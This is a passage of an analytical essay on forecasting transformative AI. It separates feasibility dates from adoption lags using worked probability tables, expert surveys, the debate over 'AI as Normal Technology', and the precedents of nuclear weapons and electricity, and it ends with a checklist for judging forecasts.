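| 2035 (40%) | 2038: 12% | 2045: 16% | 2060: 12% |
| 2045 (30%) | 2048: 9% | 2055: 12% | 2070: 9% |

Feasibility by 2040 is 70% likely, but only three of the nine pairs give wide use by then:

**9% + 12% + 12% = 33%**

The cumulative probability of wide use reaches 49% in 2045 and 58% in 2048, so the median is 2048. That is 13 years after the median feasibility date of 2035, although the median lag is only 10 years, because medians, unlike averages, don't generally add up. The average feasibility date of 2036.5 plus the average lag of 12.4 years does give the average date of wide use, 2048.9. The 13-year figure is rough, because with so few possible dates the median moves in jumps. One more percentage point of probability by 2045 would have made the median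 2045.

The range of dates matters more. It widens from 15 years for feasibility to 37 years for wide use. A forecaster who added ten years to every feasibility date would predict wide use between 2040 and 2055, but there is a 42% chance that the real date falls outside that range.

The table also assumes that the technology will eventually spread. If there is a 10% chance that it never does, every probability in the table shrinks by a tenth, and the probability of wide use by 2040 falls to 30%.

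### When early feasibility goes with a short lag

The feasibility date and the adoption lag may share a cause. Heavy investment, for example, could bring an invention forward and also pay for the equipment its users need. Suppose the three lags, from shortest to longest, have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% if the invention becomes feasible in 2030; 22.5%, 55% and 22.5% if in 2035; and 10%, 30% and 60% if in 2045. The overall probability of each date and each lag is the same as before, and only the probabilities of their combinations have changed.

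An early feasibility date could instead go with a long adoption lag, because a technology can become feasible before the rest of the world is ready for it, as Faraday's generator did. The last row of the table reverses the pairings to show this.

| Assumption | Wide use by 2035 | By 2040 | Median | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 9% | 33% | 2048 | 9% |
| Early feasibility, short lag | 18% | 36% | 2045 | 18% |
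| Early feasibility, long lag | 3% | 21% | 2048 | 3% |

Linking early dates to short lags barely changes the chance of wide use by 2040, but it doubles both the chance that wide use comes very early and the chance that it comes very late. The link therefore matters more to someone preparing for an early surprise than to someone who only needs a central estimate. It seems more likely for software that runs on existing devices, because the progress that makes the software feasible early will probably also improve it quickly. The opposite link, between early dates and long lags, is more likely for anything that has to wait for new infrastructure.

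### What published forecasts ask about

Most forecasts of advanced AI give only the feasibility date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Its two main questions were about *high-level machine intelligence*, reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and *full automation of labour*, reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." For individual tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to.

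The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The 69 years between these dates do not measure how long employers would take to adopt the machines, because the later date requires only capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, wrongly describes it as requiring economic deployment as well.

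The instruction rules that reading out, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three of their surveys since 2016 and don't know why. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the surveys, put the two questions to different participants. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only those asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some people may also have considered adoption despite the instruction, but nobody can tell how much of the gap that explains.

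The form of the question also made a large difference. Researchers who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. A forecaster can use 2047 as an estimate of feasibility, with a wide range around it, but needs another source for the adoption lag. The estimate is also old by now, and it was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey.

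Other forecasts set different conditions. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the condition was that machines beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, excluding those that law or custom reserves for humans. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a survey that asked what share of human tasks machines could feasibly do. The median answer was 21.5% at the time of the survey, with 60% predicted for ten years later.

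Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, extrapolated from experienced workers' ratings of AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. If recent trends continue, they expect AI to reach success rates of 88 to 97% on most such tasks by 2030. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considered a much more demanding condition, which it called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

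| Forecast | What AI has to be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Most text-based tasks, at minimally sufficient quality | 2030 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

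None of these conditions requires anyone to use the system. They differ so much in difficulty that the first and third forecasts could both be right.

Some definitions don't make clear whether the technology must already be in use. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that this describes the state of the world rather than a machine. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. If they are right, a date for AGI in this sense already includes much of the adoption lag, and adding a separate lag would count that part twice.

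### The argument that AI will take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor made their full case in the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from a new method to its effects into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
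|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

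The second stage takes time because doing a task in a test is easier than doing it dependably. Suppose a job consists of ten text-based tasks in a row and AI succeeds at each one 88 to 97% of the time, as Mertens and colleagues expect for 2030. If the errors are independent and nobody checks the work, it gets all ten right only this often:

**0.88¹⁰ ≈ 28% to 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%**

A business could build in checks, but then it needs people or other software to do them.

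Safety concerns slow the third stage. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Buyers have some reason to be cautious. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

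Caution also delays later versions of systems that improve only through use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades because engineers couldn't safely put each version on many more roads than the last. For technologies like self-driving cars, the adoption lag of one version therefore delays the feasibility date of the next.

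The fourth stage is the one that delayed the electric factory. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. Narayanan also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. Official projections now show the occupation growing for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists have some ability that AI lacks. But employment is an indirect measure of adoption. Radiologists could use AI on every scan and still be in demand if patients had more scans.

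This evidence makes a lag of zero very unlikely for most of the economy, but it is weaker support for a lag of decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's core claim is that AI's benefits and risks come from deploying it, not from developing it. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this strikes many readers as almost a tautology. A claim like that can't be used to estimate the lag in years. Their estimate comes instead from comparing AI with electricity, computing and the internet, all of which required people to buy or build expensive equipment. They accept that new AI features now reach users at once, but think this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

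### Replies to the argument

One reply is that AI can adapt itself to the workplace. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around the motor, but a sufficiently capable AI system could learn how an office already operates. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares this to a lawyer consulting a paralegal. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities.

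It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while the essay looked at the most cautious ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through an institution. AI as Normal Technology counters with an American Medical Association survey. In that survey, most doctors used AI, but often for jobs like transcribing notes, and only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

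The two surveys evidently counted different things, and neither figure shows how often AI changed a treatment. Both show that a doctor can start using a chatbot long before the hospital changes anything. The lag may therefore be close to zero for individuals but still long for institutions. AI Futures Project itself expects more obstacles in industry, where companies would have to build robots and refit factories.

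New firms might also replace slow ones. Second Thoughts suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could out-compete everyone who waits. The relevant lag would then be the time newcomers take to grow rather than the time old firms take to reorganise. If AI-based firms began with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have half of it in less than six years. Such growth is plausible in translation or bookkeeping, but much less so for hospitals and airlines, which need licences, buildings and years of trust before they can double in size.

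Competition could force the remaining firms to adopt sooner, but it speeds up adoption more reliably than it speeds up the benefits. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of legal services, where if AI helps one side produce more documents, the other side has to do the same. Both firms then adopt quickly, but their clients gain little.

These arguments are all about the lag, so the worked forecast can show how much they matter. The probabilities below are illustrative and don't come from either side. The feasibility dates are the same as before and are independent of the lag.

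| View of the lag | 3 years | 10 years | 25 years | Wide use by 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI integrates itself, new firms win | 50% | 40% | 10% | 47% | 2045 |
| Original example | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% | 2048 |
| Institutions set the pace | 5% | 25% | 70% | 11% | 2055 |

Two people who agree on what AI will be able to do, and when, could therefore give estimates of its use in 2040 that differ by a factor of four.

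Evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor more on firms than on individuals, who have taken up generative AI unusually fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains within narrow tasks. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the American firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. However, one would expect shallow use in firms about three years after ChatGPT's release, whether reorganisation eventually takes ten years or forty.

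Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. A better test would be whether an industry with strict safety rules reorganises around AI within a few years. They name one development that would make them more likely to be wrong: AI that improves itself. This would happen inside a laboratory, where most of the obstacles they describe don't apply.

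### Effects that need only one user

A technology must be widely used to raise national productivity much. If it raises a firm's output by 20%, and the firms using it produce 5% of national output, the country's output rises by 1%. Other effects require very few users, or only one.

| Effect | Who has to use the technology | What to add to the feasibility date |
|---|---|---|
| Higher national productivity | Firms across the economy | Time to spread and to reorganise |
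| Fewer jobs in an occupation | Many of its employers | Time for those employers to change how they work |
| Military advantage | One army | Procurement, training and new tactics |
| Faster research | One laboratory | A short trial, then however long experiments take |
| A new kind of crime | One group | Time to get access and learn |

In the worked forecast, an effect that follows within a year of feasibility is 70% likely by 2040, while one that requires half of all firms to adopt the technology is 33% likely.

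AI laboratories are the clearest case, because they build the systems, know how to use them and need almost no one's permission. AI Futures Project bases most of its argument on three kinds of user, namely the laboratories, the government and the military. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One of their most frequent worries was that progress would speed up out of public view, which surveys of adoption would miss entirely.

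A short lag doesn't make the effect large, though. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether, in the next few years, AI could advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, gave it 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. One reason for doubt is that it can take a long time to find out whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

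Narayanan and Kapoor allow for most of this. In 2025 they wrote that self-improving AI might cause some sudden effects even if wide diffusion stayed slow. They went further in May 2026, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson in *AI as Normal Technology*. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had accepted their view of the labour market, since American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%, but thought the dangers of AI justified extraordinary government action. They answered that they had never used slow diffusion to argue that misuse was unlikely, and noted that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares.

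Slow adoption is therefore reassuring about jobs but not about security. One criminal group can use a new hacking tool as soon as it has access, while the hospitals and councils it attacks have to find the money, install the defences and train their staff. Attackers keep their advantage for as long as defenders lag behind. This is a reason to give defenders early access to new systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release could give them more time.

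### Nuclear weapons and electricity

The United States first tested a nuclear weapon on 16 July 1945 and had used two against Japan by 9 August, 24 days later. Electric motors took 36 years to go from their first use in an American factory to supplying half of factory horsepower. The bomb was adopted faster partly because a weapon needs only one user, and partly because the American government had made the complementary investments before the test, building the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium and preparing the aircraft and crews. Factory owners had to make such investments after electric motors were available, one building at a time.

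The same physics was adopted far more slowly when it had to be sold to customers. By WIPO's figures, nuclear power took 24 years to go from a prototype to 1% of the French market. Nuclear weapons changed world politics within weeks, even though only nine countries have them after eighty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with the nuclear bomb. A nuclear explosion leaves no doubt that the project has succeeded, and its effect is immediate. They expect people to disagree about whether AGI exists, and nothing in particular to happen the day a company announces it. The bomb also requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas rivals can match a leading AI system within months. A country's lead in AI might therefore be too short to matter much. But if powerful AI is that easy to match, more armies and criminal groups will have it soon after it becomes feasible.

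Which of the two precedents to use depends on the effect being forecast. Electricity is the better guide to AI's effect on national productivity, but it would be a poor guide to what one laboratory or army could do with an AI system. A single date for "transformative AI" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster says which effect it refers to.

### Checks on a forecast of transformative technology

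- **Find the condition that would make the forecast come true.** It may be a test score, a working system, a level of use or a change in economic growth. If the forecaster gives only a label, such as AGI, the date can't be checked or combined with a lag.
- **See whether the date already includes a lag.** Adding ten years to a feasibility date may be reasonable. Adding them to a date for AI that "does most work" may count the same delay twice.
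- **Name the users.** Write down who has to adopt the technology for the predicted effect to happen, and use a lag for those users. A count of chatbot users is no evidence about armies, and a lag for factories is no evidence about laboratories.
- **Compare the ranges.** A forecast of wide use should normally have a wider range than the forecast of feasibility behind it. If it doesn't, the forecaster has probably treated the lag as known.
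- **Look for the probability that it never happens.** Many forecasts assume success and give only the timing, as in "2050, if before 2100".
- **Ask how the forecaster put the question.** When two forms of one question give 17 and 34 years, a shift of five years between surveys may mean very little.
- **Examine the demonstration.** In May 2026 Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had neither released the code nor reported checking whether the agents had copied it. They still counted it as further evidence that agents can work alone for long periods.
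- **Change one assumption.** Double the longest lag, or link it to the feasibility date, and recalculate. If a decision depends on wide use by 2040 and the answer moves from 47% to 11%, more research on the lag will help more than another estimate of feasibility.
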